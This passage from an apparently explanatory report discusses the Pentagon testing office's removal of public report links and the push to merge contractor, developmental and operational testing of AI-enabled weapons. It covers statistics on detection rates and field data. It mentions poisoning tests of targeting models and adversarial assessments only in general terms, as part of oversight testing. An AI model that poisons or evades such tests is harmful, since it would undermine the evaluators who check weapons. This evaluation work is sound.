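POGO replied that the removal appears to break the law. One statute requires DOT&E to send Congress an unclassified annual report with no restrictions on its distribution. Another requires the Department to post such reports on a public website. POGO saw no clear way for a general desire for security to override either statute.

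The Department's concern has some basis, since someone who read ten years of entries on one weapon could learn which weaknesses had persisted and might guess which ones remain. Removing the links does very little to prevent this. On 17 August the files were still on the same website, available to anyone who had their addresses or could find them with a search engine, and a foreign intelligence service would presumably have saved copies years ago. The change mostly hinders people with less time, such as local reporters and congressional staff.

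Outsiders can therefore still read the annual reports, and POGO has put links to all those it found on one page. DOT&E publishes one report a year, so a missing one is easy to spot. Losing access to the oversight lists matters more. Viewing the current list now requires a Common Access Card, the identity card of military personnel and some government employees and contractors, and because the lists come out irregularly, outsiders cannot be sure they have them all. Without the list, a reader who finds no entry on an AI-enabled weapon in an annual report cannot tell whether DOT&E had nothing to report that year or does not oversee the weapon.

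### Whether earlier data can replace separate tests

DOT&E wants to combine tests because it has fewer people and programs are moving faster. In the introduction to its fiscal year 2025 report, it proposes to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the divisions between contractor, developmental and operational testing. Evaluators would draw on data from a weapon's whole life, including the contractor's own tests, security certification and early use by military units. Testers would find cyber vulnerabilities sooner, when they are much cheaper to fix, and would not have to repeat work that others had done properly.

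Operational testers have good reason to join a program early, because poisoning tests take months and a two-week operational test is too short for them. Early involvement also gives testers a say in what the aircraft records. DOT&E argued in its fiscal year 2024 report that operational testers who join early can make sure the program builds in the instruments they will need. For a model, these would include a log of versions and confidence scores.

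*Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reported GAO's earlier finding that the Department's policies did not fully provide for early and repeated testing. This finding supports the part of the argument that calls for testing earlier and more often, but it is much weaker support for dropping the last test. It also suggests that in 2025 the integrated approach was still more an intention than a regular practice.

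Whether earlier data can replace a separate event depends on what the data measure. A March test showing that the loader rejects unsigned files is still valid in May if nobody has changed the software. Detection rates are less likely to hold under different conditions. Suppose the developer's model finds 9,500 of 10,000 launchers in stored images, and then 14 of 20 in flights with an ordinary crew. Pooling the results gives 9,514 of 10,020, or 95%, which hides the 70% rate in flight. DOT&E wants rigorous statistics for combining results from different events. A competent analyst who knew that the conditions differed would not pool these, but finding that out takes time and knowledge of the program, and DOT&E's action officers say they now have less of both.

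Data from early use by military units have a different problem, which is that they don't show how many targets a model missed. Suppose that over a month the aircraft flags 200 objects and operators confirm that 180 are launchers. The unit then knows that 90% of the flags were right, but not how many launchers the aircraft failed to flag. If it missed 20, it found 90% of them, and if it missed 200, it found only 47%. Field data are useful for detecting false alarms and changes over time, but to measure misses, testers need a place where they know the position of every target. Field data are also unlikely to show how the aircraft performs under attack, unless an enemy has attacked it and someone has detected the attack.

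Security certification provides evidence about accounts, updates and network settings, but very little about how the model behaves. Contractors can test the model thoroughly, but they have a stake in the outcome and may have trained it on images similar to those in the test.

The adversarial assessment is the hardest event to replace because it requires a trained unit, its real defenders and an attacker, all at work during the same mission. A developmental test usually lacks at least one of these. Attaching the assessment to an exercise supplies all three, but training then takes priority, which sometimes reduces the data collected on mission effects. An integrated program could sensibly move most of the cooperative phase earlier, along with the retraining and the attacks on stored images, and end with a short adversarial assessment using the model the unit will field.

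Integration also depends on staff and access to data. DOT&E would have to follow each program from its early design with about half the civilian posts it had in May 2025. It would also rely more on a data repository that it could not properly use for two months. The Department may be right that fewer, better-planned events can produce the same evidence. The fiscal year 2026 report will be the first to cover a full year under the new arrangements, and people outside the Department may have to search for it.
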